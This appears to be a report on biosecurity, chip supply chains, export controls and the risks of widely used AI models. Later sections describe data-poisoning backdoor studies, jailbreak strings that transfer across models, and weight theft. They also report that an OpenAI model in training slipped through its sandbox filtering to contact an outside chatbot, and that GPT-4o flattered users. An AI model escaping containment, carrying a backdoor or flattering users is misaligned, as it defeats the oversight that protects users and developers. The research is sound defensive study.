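A benchtop synthesiser lets its owner make DNA without ordering it. The new US policy requires machines bought with federal research money to run only jobs approved by verified screening software, with limited exceptions for offline use. According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy does not cover the many machines already in laboratories. It encourages manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins but does not require them to.

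Today's DNA synthesizers make fairly short pieces, and relatively few laboratories own one, so they are a smaller gap in screening than the suppliers that don't screen. This will change as the machines improve. Building checks into new models now would be much easier than adding them to thousands of machines later, yet IFP found nobody working full-time on the problem.

Someone could obtain a pathogen without synthetic DNA. Laboratories and culture collections hold live samples, and scientists can alter existing DNA without ordering a new sequence. IFP considers live pathogens a comparably important chokepoint. Gronvall calls DNA screening necessary but only one of many tools, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

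### When a gate reduces risk

ChinaTalk warns that a single poorly regulated supplier can defeat screening for everyone. IFP disagrees, arguing that screening can work well if about 80% of suppliers take part.

Suppose someone seeking dangerous DNA picks suppliers at random. Let c be the share of suppliers that screen, e the chance that a supplier that screens stops the order, and d the chance that a person who has been stopped gives up or is arrested before trying again. The chance that the person eventually succeeds is

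p = (1 − ce) / (1 − ce(1 − d))

The top line is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and the bottom line accounts for repeated attempts. If e is 90%, the results are as follows.

| Suppliers that screen | Success if nobody gives up or is arrested | Success if half do after each refusal | Success if nine in ten do after each refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 90% | 84% |
| 50% | 100% | 71% | 58% |
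| 80% | 100% | 44% | 30% |
| 100% | 100% | 18% | 11% |

If a refusal has no consequences, screening only diverts the order to another supplier, and a persistent buyer eventually succeeds. But if refusals lead to reports and investigations, each attempt is risky for the buyer, and screening prevents some attacks even with gaps. Raising screening coverage from 50% to 80% then achieves more than raising it from 20% to 50%. Similarly, in a more detailed model that IFP built with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, patchy screening helps little, and the benefit grows rapidly once coverage passes 50% to 60%.

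The calculation assumes that the buyer can't tell which suppliers screen. A buyer who can identify a supplier that doesn't will succeed at any coverage below 100%, so in that case ChinaTalk is right.

IFP compares this uncertainty to that created by LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police trace stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in US cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it. DNA screening requires much higher coverage. Car thieves steal repeatedly, so even a small risk of being caught each time adds up, but an attacker seeking a pathogen may need only a few successful orders.

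The new US policy may make it easier to find suppliers that don't screen orders. Federally funded scientists have to know which suppliers are certified, but a public list would also help anyone trying to avoid those suppliers. A law requiring every supplier in the country to screen would remove most of this problem, because buyers would have to assume that any supplier might do so.

Even if the United States, China and the European Union all required screening and every company complied, their laws would cover only 69% of suppliers of gene-length DNA. Reaching 80% would also take laws in other countries or voluntary screening. Forcing a buyer to look elsewhere still helps if the remaining routes are slower, need more skill or carry a greater risk of arrest, but it achieves almost nothing if another supplier sells the same product at the same price without screening.

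## Suppliers of advanced chips

Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. By comparison, about 200 companies sell gene-length DNA. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses ASML's machines to make most of the world's AI chips. Losing either company would cut the supply of chips for years. This concentration also gives governments a way to intervene, because a few companies can refuse to sell to someone who might build dangerous AI.

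### From design to data centre

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the AI chips on the open market but has no chip factories. Its engineers arrange billions of tiny switches, called transistors, using software mainly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. TSMC, a foundry (a company that makes chips that other companies design), then manufactures the chips.

TSMC builds the circuits on a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, by projecting patterns of light onto it layer by layer. Shorter wavelengths can draw finer lines. ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of what the next best machines use. Each machine produces this light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. Glass absorbs the light, so the machine steers it with extremely smooth mirrors, which ASML buys from a single supplier, the German company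 Zeiss.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor working. In the last step, called packaging, a factory mounts the processor and memory on a shared base. TSMC does most of this work too, mainly in Taiwan. In October 2025 its Arizona factory produced its first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

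The foundry market shares below are estimates by the research firm TrendForce, reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) and ANI's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The memory market shares are from Counterpoint Research, reported in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) and The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

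| Product or service | Share of the world market | Period |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML 100% | 2026 |
| Foundry work, all kinds of chip | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC (China) 5.4% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| All working memory (DRAM) | Samsung 38%, SK hynix 29%, Micron 21%, CXMT (China) 9% | Third quarter of 2026 |

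TSMC's 72.5% share understates its importance to AI, because the figure includes simple chips for televisions and cars. Industry estimates usually put its share of the most advanced chips at about 90%. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports that TSMC's four newest generations of technology brought in 79% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter.

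Buyers of memory have more choice. SK hynix's share of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) fell from 58% to 50% in one quarter, and the investment bank Bernstein estimates from export data that Samsung overtook it in the next quarter (Kwon, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). But both companies make most of their memory in South Korea, so a war there could halt production at both.

### What losing Taiwan would cost

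China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. A war, blockade or severe earthquake could stop chip exports. Estimates of the cost vary from about half a trillion dollars to ten trillion, largely because they measure different things.

In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade body, estimated that electronics makers would lose $490 billion in revenue if Taiwan's foundries stopped for a year. In 2022 the Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated that a blockade of Taiwan would cost companies that depend on its chips up to $1.6 trillion in revenue a year, not counting sanctions, military action and knock-on effects. In 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan that drew in the United States would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output. That figure includes losses from disrupted trade and financial panic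 as well as from the loss of chips. In the same model, a blockade without a war would cost about 5% of world output.

The first two estimates are probably too low now. TSMC's quarterly revenue rose from about $13 billion in the second quarter of 2021 to $40.2 billion in the same quarter of 2026, mostly because of demand for AI.

The 2021 study also estimated that replacing Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion. TSMC invested $40.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and at that rate it would take about six and a half years to spend $350 billion. Three years looks optimistic, because TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024, with help from experienced engineers in Taiwan. After a war, those engineers might be unreachable, and every country trying to rebuild would compete for ASML's machines.

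Chips already in use would keep working, so the harm would grow gradually as stocks ran out and old equipment broke. In 2021, a much milder shortage, mostly of older kinds of chip, kept carmakers from building about 7.7 million vehicles, according to the consultancy AlixPartners. The economic damage from losing Taiwan's output would be catastrophic, but the war that caused the loss would pose a greater danger of mass death.

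The Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, shows what can happen when a large supply is cut. In 2024 it carried 20 million barrels of oil a day, about 20% of world consumption, according to EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. In the second quarter, the flow was 4.9 million barrels a day, down from 21 million a year earlier, according to EIA's *Global Energy Security Data* (2026). World oil supply fell by only half as much, 8 million barrels a day, because Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates rerouted some exports and producers elsewhere pumped more, according to *The Middle East and Global Energy Markets*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA). IEA members also agreed to release 400 million barrels from emergency stocks. The flow through the strait recovered to 9.1 million barrels a day in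 the third quarter, according to Yicai's *美国称霍尔木兹海峡石油运输量第三季度增长78%* (2026). Shipping remained dangerous, and Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026) reports about 32 US-assisted crossings a day in late November, compared with 138 crossings a day of all kinds in 2025. Yet Gulf oil exports by all routes were back above 80% of pre-war levels that month, according to Ghaddar and Adomaitis, in *Gulf oil exports edge down in November*.

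Advanced chips would be harder to replace than oil. Refineries can often switch to oil from another country, but engineers design each chip for one foundry's process, and moving it to another usually takes a year or more. Members of the International Energy Agency must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, but no similar agreement covers chips.

### Chips as a way to limit dangerous AI

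*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield et al., 2024) argues that governments can control computing power more easily than data and algorithms, the other ingredients of AI. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, and regulators can count the chips. Sellers can also withhold chips from a buyer, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. Very few companies make advanced chips.

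Governments could use control over the supply of advanced chips to see who can train powerful models, give more computing power to beneficial projects, and enforce rules by refusing chips to those who break them. Sastry and colleagues also suggest chips that require several parties' consent before a very risky training run, like the permissive action links on nuclear weapons. They warn that such measures could invade privacy or concentrate power, and they recommend exempting small-scale computing from the rules.

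Computing power is a crude sign of danger. Unlike an order for synthetic DNA, an order for chips shows how much the buyer wants but not what it is for, since the same cluster could train a dangerous model or forecast the weather.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Its rules also cover foreign products made with American technology, so it can restrict sales even of chips made in Taiwan. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell China an EUV machine.

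The American rules rate a chip by its total processing performance,

T = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

US export rules restrict chips according to their total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. The main limit is 4,800. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its total is about 15,800. The first version of the rules applied only to chips that also had very fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and kept selling to China. The US government removed the connection-speed condition a year later.

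President Donald Trump's administration has since loosened the controls. The Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025) reports that the administration reversed limits on sales to a wide range of countries in May 2025, and in August announced a deal to allow some sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department said it would consider licences for chips with a T below 21,000, which it had normally refused to grant. These chips include the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Among other conditions, the volume of a chip shipped to China cannot exceed half the volume shipped to American customers.

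Tracking of large clusters has also weakened. In 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to report any cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100s. At full speed, such a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law on AI models. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the rule that would have made the reports routine. California's law and the European Union's AI Act still set computing thresholds, but for models rather than clusters.

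*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names each chip's recipient, and trusted buyers would have to report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres, where tamper-evident cameras would show whether the declared chips were still there.

### How the controls leak

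The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. He said that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules and had not knowingly diverted any chips, and he blamed buyers further down the supply chain (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into machines and sell those to data centres (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*), so Nvidia's own sales records do not show where a chip ends up.

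Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. Nvidia's general counsel had stopped sales to it in June 2025, after some inspections of shipments were blocked. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating. The Justice Department is also investigating. Senators also asked about Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang said he did not believe she was a spy and denied giving her confidential information.

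Representative Brian Mast said after an earlier closed session that Nvidia probably had controls "like a video game chip making company", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). The company now plans a new chief compliance officer, a board committee on export controls and tracking software called Fleet Intelligence, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. Smugglers will not install the software if it is optional.

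Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad and use them remotely. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports of this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Customs inspections can't detect the practice because the chips never enter China.

A third way around chip controls is distillation, which doesn't require access to the restricted chips. A developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, which can take far less computing than teaching it the same skills from scratch. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Chip controls can slow training on a model's answers but can't stop anyone from collecting them.

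Despite these leaks, the controls still have some effect, because smuggled chips cost more and their owners can't easily get repairs or buy 100,000 at once. But the controls hinder training a model much more than running one. Anyone who obtains a finished model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, can run it on a tiny fraction of the chips that trained it. The controls would therefore barely hinder a terrorist group with a stolen or openly published model.

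### Turning a chokepoint against other countries

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how governments use economic networks as weapons. Networks for money, data and goods tend to develop hubs, much like the artificial network that Albert and colleagues studied. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

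Governments have used SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, both to gather information and to cut off access. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, after pressure from the United States, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions. Export licences give American officials similar powers over chips, since they can see from applications who is buying and cut a buyer off by refusing a licence.

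But restricting supply gives other countries a reason to develop their own. Nvidia and its competitor AMD say that tighter controls could speed up China's efforts to make its own chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). Both companies would profit from looser rules, but some evidence supports their claim. Shares in Moore Threads, a Chinese chip designer, rose 500% when they began trading in December 2025. The same month, Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine that could produce EUV light but had not yet made working chips.

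China's factories have not caught up, though. Its three largest foundries had 8.5% of the world market in the second quarter of 2026, down from about 9.7% in 2022, according to UDN's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026). They have greatly expanded production of older chips, but demand has grown fastest for advanced ones.

Building around a chokepoint takes years even when the technology is familiar. Shafaq News' *IEA* (2026) reports that governments and companies are building or considering pipelines that could carry 7 million barrels of oil a day around Hormuz, at a cost of about $40 billion. Shorouk News' *الطاقة الدولية* describes a scenario in which these and other measures cut the need for oil through the strait from 20 million barrels a day to 8.5 million by 2030 and under 2 million by 2035. Chip controls could likewise work for years and still leave the United States facing a competitor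 over which it has no leverage. The controls are more worthwhile if AI is advancing so fast that the next few years matter most.

China has also used a chokepoint of its own. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric motors and in chipmaking equipment. In April 2025 it responded to new American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths, and some car factories abroad soon had to pause production. In May the United States restricted sales of chip design software to China, then lifted the restriction in July as part of a deal to restore rare earth shipments.

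In October 2025 China announced much broader controls that would have covered foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much like the American rule on chips made abroad. Three weeks later China agreed to suspend them for a year, and the United States suspended a recent expansion of its own export controls. Both countries had found that they could harm the other with such controls, but that retaliation would harm them too.

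### Locks inside the chips

Smuggling chips is profitable because a chip works equally well anywhere. Hendrycks and colleagues propose changing this through firmware, the basic software that runs a chip's hardware.

A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering messages from servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives within four milliseconds of the server's message, the chip can be no more than 600 kilometres away, since the signal had to go there and back. An owner can delay the answer, making the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it arrive sooner. Hendrycks and colleagues expect an accuracy of tens to hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. A smuggler could still fake the location by extracting the chip's secret key and putting it in a machine near the server,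 so the chip also has to resist tampering.

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would require location checks on exported AI chips. Hendrycks and colleagues go further, proposing chips that could switch themselves off in a forbidden country, connect only to approved chips, or stop working unless they regularly received a new digital licence. They accept that such locks would reduce smuggling but not end it.

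Nvidia objects that any remote off switch would help hackers. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that chips should have no kill switches or back doors, because someone other than the intended user would eventually find them. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chips it sold there had any. Foreign buyers who suspect a hidden switch have another reason to choose a different supplier.

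The objection is serious because whoever controlled such a switch would have a new single point of control over much of the world's AI, including systems that hospitals and power companies may come to depend on. But it applies to some designs much more than others. A location check that only reports to the seller can't turn anything off. A direct shutdown command is the most dangerous, since one stolen key could stop every chip at once.

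Expiring licences pose an intermediate risk. Suppose each licence lasts 90 days and the expiry dates are spread evenly. If an attack or a fault stops the licensing authority from working for a week, about 8% of the chips lose their licences, and engineers have time to restore the service before most users notice. A thief who stole the authority's key could keep smuggled chips running but could not cancel anyone's licence. The authority could still shut down all of a country's licensed chips within 90 days by refusing to renew their licences. Requiring signatures from, say, three of five governments would make that harder, if all five were willing to share the power.

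Remote shutdown already exists elsewhere in the supply chain. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded. This would keep China from capturing working factories, but the same capability means that an error or break-in at ASML could conceivably stop production that no other company can replace.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues also want AI projects to remain vulnerable to sabotage, a weakness that most security experts would try to remove. They expect that a country close to building superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would terrify its rivals. The country might dominate them if it kept control of the AI, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and because every country would know this, none would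 risk racing for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Responses would escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes on data centres. The threat works only if the projects stay vulnerable, so Hendrycks and colleagues advise countries against burying or fortifying their largest data centres. They compare this with the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections, so that rivals could leave ordinary AI services alone.

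One advantage of the plan is that it does not require countries to trust each other. Physical attacks on data centres are also possible. In March 2026, drone strikes during the Iran war damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and disrupted cloud services there.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see, whereas MAIM requires a country to strike first, based on its judgement of how close a rival's secret project is to success. The country could overestimate or understimate the rival's progress, just as warning officers nearly misjudged missile threats, and a nuclear-armed rival might retaliate for the loss of its data centres. The threshold for a strike is also unclear, because the same chips can serve customers one day and train a new model the next.

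MAIM also depends on AI staying concentrated in a few huge clusters. If better methods let developers train powerful models on fewer chips, or spread the work over many sites, rivals would have more trouble finding and stopping a project. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that inspections by AI systems might help in that case, because they could check a site without revealing its secrets. Until then, keeping data centres open to sabotage by a rival state may also leave them open to criminals and terrorists, who have no interest in a stable balance. A saboteur who can spoil a training run may also be able to copy or alter the finished model.

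## AI models used by very many people

In October 2025, OpenAI said that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. They all relied on a handful of models, which other people use unknowingly through other companies' products. Someone who can change one of these models can change the answers that millions of people get, often within a day.

### Where one change reaches everyone

Training produces a model's weights. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a vast amount of text, most of it from the public web. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The developer copies the finished weights to many servers. When a question arrives, software on the servers adds the system prompt to it, standing instructions that users don't normally see, and the answer depends on both.

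| Layer | Who can change it | How fast a change spreads | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone whose text the developer collects, contractors, staff | Months, because it affects only models trained afterwards | Train further on clean data, or start again |
| Model weights | Staff who train and release models | Hours to days, as servers load the new version | Restore the previous version |
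| System prompt | Staff of the developer, or of the company whose product uses the model | Minutes | Restore the old text |
| Servers and surrounding code | Engineers at the developer or its cloud provider | Minutes to days | Reverse the update or switch off the feature |

An intruder with the right access could make the same changes as the staff.

Developers can limit the damage from a model's weights by editing its system prompt, which is faster than replacing the weights. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users and praised their bad ideas. It had done well in automated tests and in a trial with some users, though a few expert testers thought it felt slightly off. Two days after finishing the release, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. It then restored the old weights, which took about 24 hours.

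Server faults can be harder to find than faults in a model's weights or instructions, because the weights and instructions look correct. In August 2025 a routing error at Anthropic sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different kind of work, which made the answers worse. The error affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Engineers took weeks to resolve it, partly because two other faults were lowering quality at the same time.

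### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users in public on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed its system prompt. That day, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about other things, such as a baseball player's salary. These replies stopped later the same day.

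xAI said that the change was unauthorised, told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and had bypassed the company's review process. It did not name the person responsible. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It had already had one warning. In February users had found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, which xAI blamed on an employee who had acted without approval.

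On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames. xAI traced this to an update to the code around the model at about 11 p.m. the night before. The update restored obsolete instructions, including one to match the tone of the post being answered, so Grok repeated extremist views that users had posted. The company switched off Grok's replies on X at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update. It later deleted the instructions, tested the repaired system on the posts that had drawn the worst answers, and promised more monitoring and more checks before release.

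The checks that xAI promised in May covered the system prompt, but the July fault came from other code that added to it. A reviewer who read only the main prompt could have missed the problem. Publishing the prompts did help outsiders investigate, because they could see that xAI had recently told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. xAI removed that line the same day, but blamed the fault on the obsolete instructions instead.

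Both episodes ended within a day because the answers were public and outrageous. A change that made a model slightly too confident about drug doses, or slightly worse at finding flaws in code, could last much longer, because each user would see only a few answers and most of those would look normal.

### Poisoned training data

Outsiders can reach the training data more easily than any other layer, since anyone can put a page on the web. Planting harmful text in this data is known as data poisoning, and it may let an attacker give a model a back door, which is behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. Ordinary tests would probably miss the back door because they are unlikely to include the phrase.

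Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption on 72 models trained from scratch. The models came in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and were trained with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

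The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. A hundred documents were too few to plant it, but 250 were enough in models of all four sizes, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

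The researchers found the same pattern when they retrained finished models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned ones needed.

These amounts are tiny compared with what an attacker might be able to plant. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that someone could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison about 0.27% of a widely used training set, which is about 1,700 times the share that was enough to poison the 13-billion-parameter models.

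The study does not show that 250 documents would be enough to poison today's leading models, which are much larger and train on far more text. Gibberish is also easy to teach. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers had more trouble planting back doors that produce unsafe code or get around safeguards. It also argues that attackers were never limited mainly by the number of documents, because someone who could guarantee that one page entered the training data could make that page longer. The team did not test whether a back door planted in pretraining would survive realistic post-training.

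Later results are mixed on whether back doors survive further training on clean data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) followed a model from pretraining to finished product and found that a back door planted in pretraining survived post-training on clean data. The model was one that operates a computer through typed commands. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which used models of up to 8 billion parameters, a round of clean training switched off a back door planted earlier in post-training. Back doors may be harder to remove if they are planted during pretraining, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

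Anthropic thinks poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker has to commit first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model. But there is a lot of data to inspect. If documents averaged 1,000 tokens, the training set for one of the 13-billion-parameter models would hold about 260 million documents, and about one in a million would be poisoned.

A back door does nothing until someone uses its trigger. To harm many people at once, an attacker would have to get the trigger to many copies of the model, and the planted behaviour would have to be something much worse than gibberish, such as sabotage or a hidden loyalty to one person. A developer that learned the trigger could block it on its servers within hours, well before a clean model was ready.

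### Different models, same mistakes

Using several suppliers protects against a bad update at one of them, but there are few to choose from. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and all others 12%. The shares have probably shifted since then, and the estimate excludes models that companies run on their own machines.

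Models from different suppliers may also fail in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, wrong answers picked at random would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when different companies had made them.

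*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that models also respond alike to questions with no right answer. The researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and nearly all the answers described time as a river or a weaver. Developers train on much of the same web text and use similar methods, which probably explains a lot of the overlap.

Correlated errors weaken the common safeguard of having one model check another. Suppose two models each get 10% of four-option questions wrong. If their errors are independent and random, they both give the same wrong answer to about 0.3% of questions. If instead the second model also gets half of the first model's missed questions wrong, and their wrong answers to those questions match 60% of the time, they give the same wrong answer to 3% of questions, so the check misses nine times as many errors.

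Some of the overlap in models' errors is harmless or even reassuring. Two good doctors also tend to be wrong about the same rare diseases, and a more accurate model makes fewer errors overall. The tests count all wrong answers equally, so they are weak evidence about mistakes that could hurt people.

Attackers can exploit weaknesses that models share. In 2023, Zou and colleagues showed that text strings designed to defeat the safety training of small open models also worked on commercial ones. Success rates ranged from about 2% on Anthropic's Claude 2 to more than 80% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. A company that runs its own model can block a known attack for all its users at once, but nobody can do this for open models because each owner runs a separate copy.

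Correlated errors could cause a catastrophe only if several conditions held at once. Many organisations would have to use models for the same kind of decision and face the same hard case at about the same time. The models would have to err in the same direction, so that their errors added up instead of cancelling out. The organisations would also have to act on the answers without checking them by a different method, and the harm would have to be done before anyone noticed.

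Most current uses fail at least one of these tests. If models gave thousands of hospitals the same bad advice about a rare drug interaction, the affected patients would arrive one at a time over months, and doctors could notice the pattern, though some patients would already have died. Finance comes closer, because one piece of news can reach every trading system at once and sales by one bank push down prices for the others. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which advises the G20 governments, named correlated AI behaviour in markets as a risk. But exchanges can halt trading and sometimes cancel trades. Computer security may be more worrying. If most software companies used similar models to review their code, the same kind of flaw could get into thousands of products, and an attacker could choose when to exploit it.

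### Stolen weights

A company can restore an old system prompt in minutes, but it can never be sure of getting stolen model weights back. The thief can run the model without the developer's servers, so the developer can't monitor its use, ban an account or send a fix. Safety training offers little protection, because a small amount of retraining can remove a model's refusals, as Qi and colleagues found in 2023. The thief also avoids the cost of training and most of the effect of export controls on chips.

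Two leaks show how quickly developers can lose control of a model's weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted them on a public forum, and copies kept circulating after Meta asked websites to take them down. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral leaked through an employee of one of its customers. In both cases the weights leaked through people who had permission to use them, and neither model was capable enough to be very dangerous.

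*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research institute RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defines five levels of security.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Skilled individuals who make a limited effort |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Most operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

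RAND judged that level 5 was not yet achievable and would probably take at least five years, with help from governments. It advised developers to keep fewer copies of the weights and give fewer people access to them. This advice is hard to follow when running a popular service, which needs copies in data centres around the world.

Anthropic adopted stricter protections for its most capable model in May 2025. They include more than 100 security controls and are meant to stop most attackers, but not states or sophisticated insiders. One of the controls limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's servers. If the model's weights filled 1,000 gigabytes and no more than ten gigabytes a day could leave unnoticed, copying them all would take 100 days, which would give staff time to find the thief. A thief could compress the weights, so the limit has to be low enough to allow for that.

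Other developers' commitments vary. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends roughly RAND's level 4 security for a model that could fully automate AI research, but notes that this does limited good unless other developers match it. OpenAI (2025) described its safeguards for unreleased weights only in general terms, as significant investments in cybersecurity and protection against insiders. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the model-evaluation group METR, counts 12 developers that have published safety policies. California's law on large AI models requires their developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but sets no minimum level of protection.

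The danger from one theft may shrink as newer models overtake the stolen one and defenders use them to fix weaknesses. This doesn't reduce the danger if the stolen model is already capable enough to help someone make, for example, a biological weapon.

### Who can stop a model

A few companies run the strongest models on their own servers and so can stop them. OpenAI has published the most detail about how it would do so, after several incidents with its own research models.

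In July 2026 an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, convinced OpenAI that it could not rely only on sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which it trains and tests models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI also expanded automatic monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Staff were expected to pause the monitored activity if it triggered a highest-priority alert that they could not show to be false within 30 minutes.

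In September an OpenAI model in training found a gap in the filtering around its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as planned, and staff, unsure whether to stop it, ended it by hand two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

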